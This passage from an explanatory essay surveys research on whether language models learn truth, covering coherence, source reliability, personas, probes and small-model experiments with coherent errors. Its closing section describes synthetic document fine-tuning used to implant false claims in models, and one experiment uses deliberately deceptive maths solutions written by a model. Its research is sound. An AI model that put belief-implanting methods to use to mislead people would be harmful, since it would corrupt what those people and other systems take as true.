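The choice of $D$ matters more to the debate about truth. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that an answer matches one drawn from $D$, so accuracy measures truth if the labels are determined by what is true, but agreement with the labellers if the labels come from them. The theorem applies equally well in both cases.

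Suppose a list has ten questions about whether various sweet foods make children hyperactive. In the pretraining text, 60% of writers would answer yes to all ten, 40% would answer no to all ten, and hardly anyone would mix the two. Answering yes throughout takes 0.74 bits, answering no throughout takes 1.32, and a mixed set takes far more. Maximising coherence would rule out the mixed sets and select yes throughout, which is false. The pretrained model would be 1.32 bits from $D$ if the labels came from doctors who know the trials, but only 0.74 bits away if they came from people who share the popular belief. By the theorem's standard, it is therefore a better prior for the mistaken labels than for the correct ones.

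In the same example, coherence lets one label determine all ten answers, whether the label is right or wrong. If a reliable label gives "no" as the answer to whether lemonade makes children hyperactive, the only coherent answer to the other nine questions is also no.

Qiu and colleagues answer the worry about coherent falsehoods by arguing that coherence optimisation builds on labels and everything the model learned in pretraining, and that most false belief systems contradict something in the pretraining data. They expect stronger reasoners to find contradictions that weaker ones miss. They also point out that people have usually exposed false ideologies, such as the moral defence of slavery, by showing that they conflict with something new. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of answers.

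The reply is reasonable for falsehoods that conflict with a lot of other text, but weaker for a popular error that conflicts with little else. It also makes the connection to truth depend on the pretraining data rather than on coherence. This is clearer from another of their suggestions, that the same procedure would optimise for readability if its prior predicted what people find easy to understand.

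The experiments by Qiu and colleagues are preliminary, but they show coherence and truth going together in mathematics. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems and, when instructed, wrong but convincing ones. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions in each group helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. GPT-5 was not asked to carry one error through all the problems in a group, which would have been a harder test.

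In the other, a model with a billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems. The procedure repeatedly picked some questions and had the model answer them again, given the current answers to others. Debate between two copies of a model is a special case of this, and internal coherence maximisation, an experimental method for labelling data without people, optimises a close variant. In the best configuration, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. On separate test questions, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

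The model's developers report 44.4% on this benchmark, so the procedure may only have recovered an ability the model already had. Early runs were also unstable and sometimes collapsed. Qiu and colleagues suspect the procedure had drifted into answers with high coherence and low accuracy, and they steadied it by drawing half the new answers from the original prompt. Mathematics also suits the procedure, because a wrong calculation seldom helps predict the correct answer to a different problem.

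### When agreement is evidence of truth

Formal epistemologists, who use probability to study evidence and belief, have worked out when coherence supports truth. In a simple example, a crime has ten equally likely suspects. A witness names the culprit with probability 0.5 and otherwise names one of the other nine at random, so each innocent suspect has a 1 in 18 chance of being named. When the witness names Adams, the odds that Adams did it rise by a factor of $0.5 \div \frac{1}{18} = 9$, from 1:9 to 1:1. A second independent witness who names Adams raises them to 9:1.

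| Witnesses who name Adams | Probability that Adams did it |
|---|---|
| One | 0.5 |
| Two, independent | 0.9 |
| Three, independent | 0.988 |
| Two, where the second copies the first | 0.5 |
| Two, where the second copies half the time | 0.587 |
| Any number, each no better than chance | 0.1 |

Agreement among independent witnesses can be strong evidence even if each witness is only slightly reliable. In the robbery case, if ten witnesses who each name the culprit only 20% of the time all name Adams, the probability that Adams did it rises to 0.997.

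Perfect agreement can even make witnesses less credible. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the earlier witnesses, who are each right half the time, all saw the same poster naming a random suspect and repeated it. Two who agree then have a 0.77 probability of being right. Ten who agree have a probability of only 0.12, because ten such witnesses would almost never agree unless they had seen the poster.

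BonJour, who later gave up the coherence theory, argued that if a system of beliefs stays coherent over a long period while new observations keep entering it, the most likely explanation is that it corresponds to reality. Pretraining is somewhat similar, since each new document tests a model that has to fit all the others. But the argument works only if the observations depend on the world, and a model's observations are documents.

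Agreement can also be evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the witnesses always name the culprit, and a 90% chance that each always names someone else at random. One report naming Adams leaves the probability that he is the culprit at 0.1, but two raise it to 0.5. Huemer and Olsson's proof that agreement can't help when single reports have no credibility does not cover this case, because it assumes that the reports are independent given whether Adams is the culprit. Here, both reports also depend on whether the witnesses are reliable.

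Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected that a more coherent set of beliefs can be less likely to be true. In their example, several witnesses tell a detective that they saw a man called Dunnit commit a murder, but one credible witness saw him 200 miles away. The detective concludes that Dunnit has an identical twin. His beliefs now fit together much better, but the new set can't be more probable than the old one, because it adds a claim that might be false. A common reply is that the detective presumably found evidence of the twin, and that we should take this evidence into account when judging his beliefs. The objection has little force against Qiu and colleagues, because they compare sets that answer the same questions, so no set gains coherence by adding claims. It does apply to a chatbot that explains away a contradiction by inventing something.

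Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found a difficulty that remains when the sets are the same size. Take two sets of three claims, each with a 10% chance of being entirely true. They differ in how they are likely to go wrong:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 60% |
| All three false | 60% | 10% |
| Probability that all are true, after weak reports | 0.31 | 0.28 |
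| Probability that all are true, after strong reports | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In the last two rows, an independent source has affirmed each of the three claims. A weak source is twice as likely to affirm a claim if it is true than if it is false, and a strong source is ten times as likely. Set A ranks higher with weak sources, and set B ranks higher with strong ones. So a measure of coherence that depends only on how the claims relate to one another will rank these sets wrongly for one kind of source or the other. Olsson proved a similar result for sources whose reliability is uncertain.

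Bovens and Hartmann responded by calling one set more coherent than another only if it comes out ahead at every level of reliability, which leaves pairs like this one unranked. Olsson and Stefan Schubert looked for a weaker link. They asked whether greater coherence makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, and found that on some measures it does, in the simplest cases. Coherence can still be evidence, but its strength depends on the sources, so someone who looks only at the answers can't judge how strong it is.

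Documents in a training corpus often copy one another. News sites rewrite agency reports, and bloggers and students borrow from encyclopedias. Suppose 100 documents discuss the crime with ten suspects. One witness names Adams, and 97 more documents repeat the claim. In the other two documents, two witnesses independently name Baker. Based on the three witness reports, the probability that Adams did it is 9%, and the probability that Baker did is 83%. But 98 of the 100 documents name Adams, so a model predicting another document from the same collection does best by giving Adams a probability of 98%.

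Other text could still teach the model that it was Baker. Trial transcripts, newspaper corrections and prison records depend on who committed the crime, so a model that inferred the culprit would predict them better. This is the most plausible form of the truth-tracking argument, and it requires such text to be in the corpus. Removing duplicates also helps, though software that recognises reprints may miss an article that retells the same witness's story in new words. To get from 98 documents to 9%, a model would have to infer which documents copied which, and how often witnesses of this kind are right.

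## The middle view: models learn which sources are reliable

If a model can tell what kind of writer produced each document, it doesn't need to work out which documents copied which. Medical reviews and parenting forums differ in vocabulary, spelling and layout, and in what they claim about sugar, so recognising the kind of writer early in a text helps the model predict the rest. According to the source-reliability account, a model learns in pretraining what each kind of source would write, and fine-tuning on mostly true answers then makes it answer as the reliable kinds would. The model doesn't check claims itself, so its answers are true when those sources checked their claims or copied from someone who did.

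If $s$ stands for a kind of source, the model's prediction is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{s}P(s\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{answer}\mid s)$$

Suppose 30% of documents about sugar and hyperactivity are medical reviews and 70% are forum posts, and that 95% of the reviews but only 20% of the posts deny the link. A model that can't tell which kind of document it is continuing gives the denial a probability of 0.425. Now suppose developers fine-tune it on true answers about blood types and the weather, and this raises the model's weight on reviews from 30% to 90%. The probability of the correct answer about sugar rises to 0.875, although no fine-tuning example mentioned sugar.

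This account and the imitation account can predict different answers when labellers make mistakes. If labellers repeat the sugar myth in 30 of 1,000 labels, a model that answers as medical reviews do will correctly reject the myth. But some writers are well informed about most things and still believe it, and their answers would match all 1,000 labels. If the model represents those writers as a separate kind, fine-tuning will favour them, and both accounts predict that the model will repeat the myth. So the model does better than its labellers only if its categories are too coarse to capture their particular mistakes.

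### Truthful and untruthful writers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2024, first posted in 2023). They call an individual source an agent and a group of similar agents a persona. They hypothesize that truthful agents share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them even if no single agent is right about everything. The model would then infer from a question which persona is likely to be answering it. For example, a question about why COVID vaccines are "so deadly" sounds like the start of a page on a conspiracy site.

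If that is right, it should be possible to predict whether an answer will be true before the model writes it. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these whether the coming answer would be true. The best probe scored about 65% on F1, an accuracy measure they weighted because more answers were false than true. It beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't just identifying topics that Alpaca knew well.

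The probe may have been detecting Alpaca's confidence, though, rather than a kind of writer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on ordinary trivia for six open models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.73 and 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in. A question about where Hungerford is doesn't suggest a conspiracy theorist, so a persona is an unlikely explanation. When a model answered "I don't know", the probe had usually rated the question very low, which fits confidence better. The same probes scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on school mathematics problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also found that simple probes predict success less well when a model reasons at length before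 answering.

Joshi and colleagues' other experiment on Alpaca is harder to explain by confidence. They fine-tuned the model on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with false answers. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BigBench, after removing any that resembled the training questions. As a control, they fine-tuned it on ordinary questions and answers from two other datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

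| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The gain on TruthfulQA is large, and it also appeared when a whole category, such as misconceptions, was held out of training. But Alpaca may partly have picked up the style of the benchmark's true answers, which often begin with "no". The BigBench questions are a better check. Training on true answers raised the score there by only 5 points, with a margin of error of more than 10 on each score. Training on false answers lowered it by 23.5 points, too much to put down to chance. So this experiment shows more clearly that untruthfulness spreads to a new set of questions than that truthfulness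 does.

The account would explain why training on TriviaQA didn't help. Every kind of source gives the same answer to most trivia questions, so true answers to them don't favour one kind over another. The account wouldn't explain why Alpaca became less truthful.

To control what the model had read, Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each equation begins with the name of an agent. Each operator has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to call true. A truthful agent uses the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%. In one world, some agents are truthful about every operator. In the other, each of the main agents is truthful about only half of them:

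| Agent | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World with a truthful group: A and B | true | true | true | true |
| World with a truthful group: C | false | false | false | false |
| World without one: A | true | true | false | false |
| World without one: B | false | false | true | true |
| World without one: C | false | true | false | true |
| New agent G, in both worlds | true | true | true | never shown |

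In the world with a truthful group, the model predicted that G would use the true meaning of the fourth operator. In the other world it predicted the false meaning, apparently because G most resembles A, who is wrong about that operator. The model's data included the true meaning of every operator in both worlds, but only the first world had anything that connected those meanings to one another.

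This is good evidence that a model can group sources and extend a group's habits to a new case, but not that it can tell which group is right. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, and the version they used for probing had two truthful agents and two untruthful ones, so swapping the words "true" and "false" throughout would describe an equally likely set of equations. On the source-reliability account, a model learns which group to follow only from later training.

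Later training might not need to change much. Joshi and colleagues trained two probes on the model's activations for equations with the fourth operator, one to read the true answer and one to read the false answer. For every agent, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, far above the control probes. The model seems to compute both answers and then give the one that fits the agent. If large models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they give. That would explain why about 160 TruthfulQA examples improved Alpaca as much as four times that number did.

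Later work has applied the idea to finished chatbots. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), a study of probes, describes and builds on the Persona Selection Model, which Marks and colleagues proposed the same year. According to this proposal, pretraining supplies a wide range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

### Recognising a source by what it has already claimed

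Joshi and colleagues' small models could identify an agent by its name. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed that clue and asked whether a model could still learn to distinguish truthful from untruthful text. They assumed only that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near false ones.

As evidence for the assumption, they counted the events that annotators had labelled certainly false in 2,913 news articles. About 2.1% of events had this label, and two events from the same article both had it about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation counts as a false event even if the sentence is true. The count may therefore show only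 that denials tend to appear in the same articles.

Each training example in their artificial world is a sequence of four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example is "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". A bit hidden from the model decides whether the sequence is true. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator draws both at random from $N$ possibilities. But if the model has memorised that the capital of France is Paris and the sequence gives Rome, it can infer that the next attribute will be random too.

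The benefit of inferring the bit shows up in the loss on the last token. A model that ignores the bit does best by giving the memorised attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreading the rest evenly. A model that infers it can be certain in true sequences and spread its probability evenly in false ones. For large $N$, the losses in bits are:

| | Ignores the hidden bit | Infers the hidden bit |
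|---|---|---|
| True sequence (share $\rho$) | $-\log_2\rho$ | $0$ |
| False sequence (share $1-\rho$) | $\log_2 N-\log_2(1-\rho)$ | $\log_2 N$ |

Averaging each column and subtracting leaves

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is the binary entropy of $\rho$, the average information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with that probability. If 80% of sequences are true, inferring the bit saves 0.72 bits per sequence. If 99% are true, it saves only 0.08 bits, because there is seldom a falsehood to detect. Carefully cleaned text therefore gives a model less reason to learn the difference between true and false. In a fully trained version of the model, the researchers found that the distinction appeared later as $\rho$ rose, and not at all when every sequence was true.

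A one-layer model, trained with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, learned in two phases. It first memorised the facts, within about 1,000 batches of examples, and at that point gave the memorised attribute a probability close to 1 even in false sequences. A probe trained to tell true sequences from false ones succeeded only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false first statement.

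The researchers traced how a simplified version of the model does this. One can treat a list of activations as an arrow with a length and a direction. When the model reaches the second subject, it combines what it has stored about the first subject with the first attribute in the text. One part of the result points towards the expected attribute, and another points away from the observed one. These parts cancel if France comes with Paris but not if it comes with Rome, so the arrow is longer for Rome.

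Layer normalisation, which most language models use, then rescales every arrow to the same length. Suppose the part that favours "British" has length 1, and a false first statement adds a leftover of length 2 at right angles to it. Rescaling to length 1 leaves the "British" part unchanged in the true sequence but shrinks it to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, in the false one. The prediction is therefore sharper after a true statement than after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this simplified model, a linear probe can separate true from false at the first attribute with the rescaling but not without it.

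In this world, "true" means only the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If 60% of texts linked sugar to hyperactivity, the same mechanism would treat the link as true. The model would then treat a medical review that began by denying the link as a false sequence, and would become less confident in well-known facts later in the review.

The false attributes are also random, unlike most real falsehoods. If every untruthful writer instead gave the same wrong attribute for each subject, inferring the bit would still save exactly $H_2(\rho)$, since a model given the bit could predict every attribute perfectly. But the bit would then indicate which of two consistent pictures a writer holds, and those pictures would be symmetric except in frequency, as in the arithmetic world.

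Larger models behave partly as the theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on English sentences paired by truth. The models first memorised, then separated true sentences from false ones. The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, on sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, it gave the correct word a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Moving its activations along the line from the average false sentence to the average true one raised the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. But a model might also lower its confidence by picking up a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt, without representing the writer as unreliable. The researchers present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel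 and colleagues (2026) have since found that some truth signals in large models are general while others work only in one domain.

### Weighing many human answers

A model's training data includes many sources on most questions, so the model also needs some way to combine them. In a 2024 essay written as a dialogue, Owain Evans, one of TruthfulQA's creators, suggested that a model which answers immediately does something like take a weighted vote of human answers from relevant documents, giving more weight to those resembling the sources that led to true answers in fine-tuning. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. A chatbot of the time would immediately confirm that the theorem is true, but its answer almost certainly wouldn't be based on evaluating the proof, which most people who can state the theorem haven't done either.

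A weighted vote can do better than copying any typical source. Suppose three forum posts, each from a writer who is right 60% of the time, say that sugar makes children hyperactive, and one medical review from a source that is right 95% of the time says it doesn't. A simple majority vote would favour the posts. But if the sources are independent and the odds were even beforehand, the three posts multiply the odds that it does by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, and the review multiplies the odds that it doesn't by 19. The probability that it doesn't is therefore 0.85. This is why Evans rejects the comparison with a parrot. The model combines many people's judgements rather than repeating one person's, and a system that does this well can beat non-experts on almost any subject without assessing the evidence itself.

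Evans gave no new experimental results and called parts of the essay speculative. The essay also includes a good objection to the voting picture. Models can answer simple mathematical questions that appear nowhere in their training data, so there are no votes to count. A model might also work out an answer during training as it finds a compact way to store related facts, although Evans thought this unlikely for complex scientific questions.

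The weighted vote describes only immediate answers. Current models often write out a chain of thought first, and the reasoning is then more likely to determine the answer. Developers can also train a model on conclusions that an earlier model reached by reasoning. The new model's immediate answers may then include some that no human source gave, so the weighted vote describes less of what a model does as developers do more of this training.

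### Whether models learn whom to trust

The discussion so far has covered how sources affect what a model says, but they might also affect what it learns. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model would learn more from a source that had been reliable before.

The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two kinds of text. Definitions stated which alias belonged to whom, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Questions and answers used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. Definitions with one string always matched the answers, and those with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with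 each string, without any questions or answers about the new aliases.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if the definition had come from the reliable source. The strings were random, so the difference must have come from the first stage of training. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs, first became noticeable at a billion parameters, and grew with model size.

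One result complicates this view. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable one. They couldn't explain this. The model may have learned to distrust the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one, although the reliable source did come out ahead when they combined the two stages of training. "Reliable" here means only that a source's definitions helped to predict other text in the same dataset, so a propaganda outlet would count as reliable in a corpus full of its own reprints.

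Nobody has shown the same effect with real pretraining text, and the evidence from more realistic documents is mixed. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false claims by fine-tuning models on invented documents, and found that making the people and institutions in them look more or less credible had little effect. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that telling a model plainly that a document was false did little to reduce its belief in the claims. The model believed them much less if a credible expert denied them or if the document was attributed to a known fiction author. Perhaps models distinguish broad kinds of text, such as fiction and reporting, better than they distinguish a famous institute from an obscure one.

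Models have done surprisingly badly in tests of whether they trust reliable sources in the prompt more than unreliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named news outlet had given a different figure, and asked again. The correlation between how much a model changed its answer and how reliable the outlet was, by outside ratings, averaged only 0.03, and the correlation with the outlet's popularity was only 0.07.

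Ignorance of the outlets explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each outlet first, the models' ratings correlated with the outside ratings at 0.41. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) likewise found that models which process both images and text partly agree with a professional rating of eight news outlets' credibility. So models have some information about which outlets are reliable, but don't use it much unless prompted. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were better at moving towards figures that improved their answers, but no better at favouring reliable outlets. They seem to have judged the figures by what they had already learned about the subject.

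*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a starker case. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them a predictor's choice and its accuracy. Both models moved towards the predictor's choice when its accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing, and even when it was 0%, which should have ruled that option out. By contrast, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models learned to adjust their trust in a source from a record of past interactions.

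These failures count against a strong version of the source-reliability account, in which models have a general ability to judge which sources are reliable and apply it everywhere. They don't refute the account itself, because a model could learn to answer as encyclopedias do without learning to judge the reliability of a newspaper that a user mentions.

### Where reliable sources are wrong

On this account, training a model to be truthful can make it more likely to repeat errors that reliable sources share. Until the 1980s, medical textbooks mostly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and doctors now know that a bacterium causes many of them. In a hypothetical example, a model is trained only on text from before 1975, and 95% of textbooks and 60% of other writers in that text give the mistaken cause. If textbooks have a weight of 30% before fine-tuning, the model gives the mistaken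 answer a probability of 0.705. Fine-tuning on true answers about other subjects might raise that weight to 90%, which would raise the probability of the mistaken answer to 0.915.

On the truth-tracking account, the model could do better if the older text contained enough evidence, such as case reports of ulcers that healed after antibiotics. The source-reliability account implies that the model could not do better even with that evidence. Evans expects methods that combine human judgements to fail when everyone shares a strong bias, and Joshi and colleagues predict that truthfulness won't extend to subjects on which the training text contains no true statements.

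The account also predicts that a model will undervalue a true claim that appears only in a style associated with unreliable sources. If badly spelled forum posts are right about a drug's side effect and every encyclopedia is wrong, the model should learn both answers but give the encyclopedias' answer to an ordinary question. A prompt written like a forum post might elicit the correct answer.

The closest evidence comes from a variation on Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment in which each source was only mostly reliable or mostly unreliable. When the good source was right 95% of the time and the bad one wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the good source's false definitions more than the bad source's true ones, even though the training data included answers that contradicted those false definitions. When the strings marking the sources carried no information about reliability,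 the model favoured the definitions that matched the answers. In this small model, a source's track record could outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim.

The result for the forum would be different under Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism, which depends on whether a writer's earlier claims match what the model has memorised, not on style. A badly spelled post that began with several well-known facts would make the model more confident. But it would be more confident in whatever it had memorised about the drug, which would still be the encyclopedias' answer if that was the more common one.

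## Whether training and trained models reject consistent falsehoods

Coherent errors are the hard case for the truth-tracking account, because they agree with one another just as true statements do. To test how models handle them, some researchers trained small models from scratch on text with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Others trained large pretrained models further on thousands of documents repeating one falsehood.

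### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models only on worked solutions to mathematical problems. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format, so neither frequency nor style favours the correct one.

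For example, one problem is to expand and simplify $3(2x+5)-4x$, and the correct answer is $2x+15$. In one version of the corpus the errors are random, so a mistake in one step might lead to $2x+11$. In the other version the errors are coherent, because every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule. For brackets the rule is $a(b+c)=ab+c$, which gives $2x+5$ here.

The usual test for a preference for correct answers compares the probabilities a model assigns to a correct solution and a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution a higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. But a model could score high on this test without any preference for correct answers.

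Suppose a model only copies the frequencies in its training text. Half of the solutions are correct, so it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If errors come in $N$ equally common forms and the model can't tell which to expect, it divides the other 0.5 among them:

| Equally common errors | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of each error | Correct answer's share against one error | Correct answer's share against all errors |
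|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 80% | 50% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 92% | 50% |

If half the solutions are correct and the rest are divided among two or more possible errors, the correct answer wins every pairwise comparison. Krestnikov's corpus contains only one wrong solution per problem, but a model that hasn't memorized that solution will spread its probability over the kinds of error it has seen elsewhere.

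Krestnikov's remedy was to compare the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}$$

This is possible because the program that wrote the errors can list every error it might have made on a given problem, about 12 on average. A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however long the list is. The results, averaged over four training runs at each size, were:

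| Parameters | Random errors: pairs in which the correct answer wins | Random errors: correct answer's share | Coherent errors: correct answer's share | Coherent errors: share when solutions are equally long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

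The largest of these models favours correct answers over random errors, but by 9 points above the neutral value rather than the 37 that the pairwise test suggests. The smaller models show no preference. Very small models also assign probability to answers they have never seen, so their low scores don't mean that they prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus without errors, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A slight preference in the smallest models could therefore go unnoticed.

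A second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, gave nearly the same result at 86 million parameters (59.4%), and the preference was already visible at 12 million.

Models of every size showed no preference for correct solutions over coherent errors. The correct solutions' shares are a little under 50% because the wrong solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Most of the gap from 50% disappears among solutions of equal length.

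Even the 9-point preference does not lower the training loss. Half of the solutions are wrong, so the loss is lowest for a model whose share is exactly 50%. A share of 59% would raise the loss by only about 0.02 bits per solution, so training does little to correct it. Correct answers may be easier to learn than arbitrary ones. Some of the probability the model assigns to errors may also go to malformed answers that are not on the list, which would inflate the share.

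Still, scattered errors can make a model's answers more accurate even if the model has no preference for truth. Such errors divide probability among many wrong answers, so a chatbot that gives its single most probable answer is more likely to be right. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions in this way, those trained with random errors got 52.8% of problems right, against 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors.

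Frequency matters too. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct answer a share of 20%, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. Correct answers therefore kept an advantage over their frequency even when heavily outnumbered. Coherent errors were different. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. (The pairwise test is fair here, because each problem has only one possible error.)

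### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims made in the first version of the study. One was that models prefer correct answers at every size. Another was that coherent errors beat correct answers because their text is simpler, but this apparent effect of simplicity turned out to come from length. The most important was that models prefer truth more strongly as the description length of the false system grows, so that they would reject complicated falsehoods more strongly than simple ones.

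Two experiments had seemed to support that last claim. In one, each problem in the corpus used one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's score on the pairwise test from 47% to 79%. The new measure hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the whole increase came from dividing the probability of a false answer between two rules.

The other experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. A longer table gave the model more to memorise. At 86 million parameters, lengthening the table from one number to 64 raised the correct answer's share of the probability from 55.6% to 71.8% when it was compared only with the error in the corpus. When it was compared with all the errors the table could have produced, its share fell slightly, to 51.3%. The model hadn't fully learned the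 longer table, so it spread its probability over the possible errors, which looked like a preference for truth in the first comparison.

The table with only one number is the exception to the finding about coherent errors. It is a single consistent rule, with one possible error per problem and solutions of matching length, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every size, from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but notes that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Perhaps the rule did worse because the model saw other multiplications done correctly in the same text, whereas the false rules in the main corpus applied to every problem of their type.

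A further experiment kept the list of possible errors the same, at about 17 per problem, and changed how the corpus chose among them. The choice could be random, or it could depend on the last digit of one or more numbers in the problem. These models were larger and faced new problems. At 474 million parameters, the shares were:

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
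| At random | 54.9% |
| By a formula using all the numbers, which the model never learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% |

So the preference for truth disappeared when the model could learn which error to expect. The same contrast between random and one-digit choices appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

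The 43.4% seems partly to reflect uncertainty about arithmetic, so it isn't enough to show that the model prefers the false system. Compared only with the one wrong answer that would have appeared in the corpus, the correct answer still had a share of about 65%. If these averages held for a single problem, the model would give about 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 24% to that wrong answer, and the remaining third to errors that wouldn't have appeared in the corpus for that problem. Krestnikov can't settle the matter from the saved results, and the two corpora also contained different problems.

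A person could expose the false rule for brackets by setting $x=1$. Then $3(2x+5)$ is 21, but the false expansion $6x+5$ gives 11. The rule contradicts the rest of mathematics, but a model can predict Krestnikov's solutions without making that check. The result therefore counts against the idea that training has a built-in preference for truth, but not against the more careful version of the truth-tracking account, which holds that training disfavors a false claim only when the claim makes other text harder to predict.

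Krestnikov has one suggestive result on that version. In some corpora, the solutions also included checks that tied the false rule to another area of mathematics. The correct solution then won 70.9% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million, compared with about half without the checks. The truth-tracking account predicts this increase. But Krestnikov ran only the pairwise test with the checks and declines to interpret the trend, since the checks may also have given the errors more than one form.

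Where the test was fair, results on real prose matched those on mathematics. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an even mix of original and altered text, models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs. Consistent renaming leaves most of a text's structure intact, as in the map on which two towns have swapped places. However, Krestnikov did not match the paragraphs for length.

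These results come from one author and mostly from one family of mathematical corpora. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the preference against random errors may depend on their design. A 413-million-parameter model of an older type barely showed it, at 51.2%, while a newer design of about the same size scored 56.8%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Those models also differ in that they have already been trained on a large part of what people have written by the time they encounter a new falsehood.

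### Implanting a falsehood in a model that knows better

Developers sometimes want a model to accept a false claim, for instance to test how it would behave in a hypothetical situation. One way is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on invented documents written as if the claim were true. *Believe It or Not* measured how firmly models accept such claims and found that the apparent credibility of the documents' sources made little difference.

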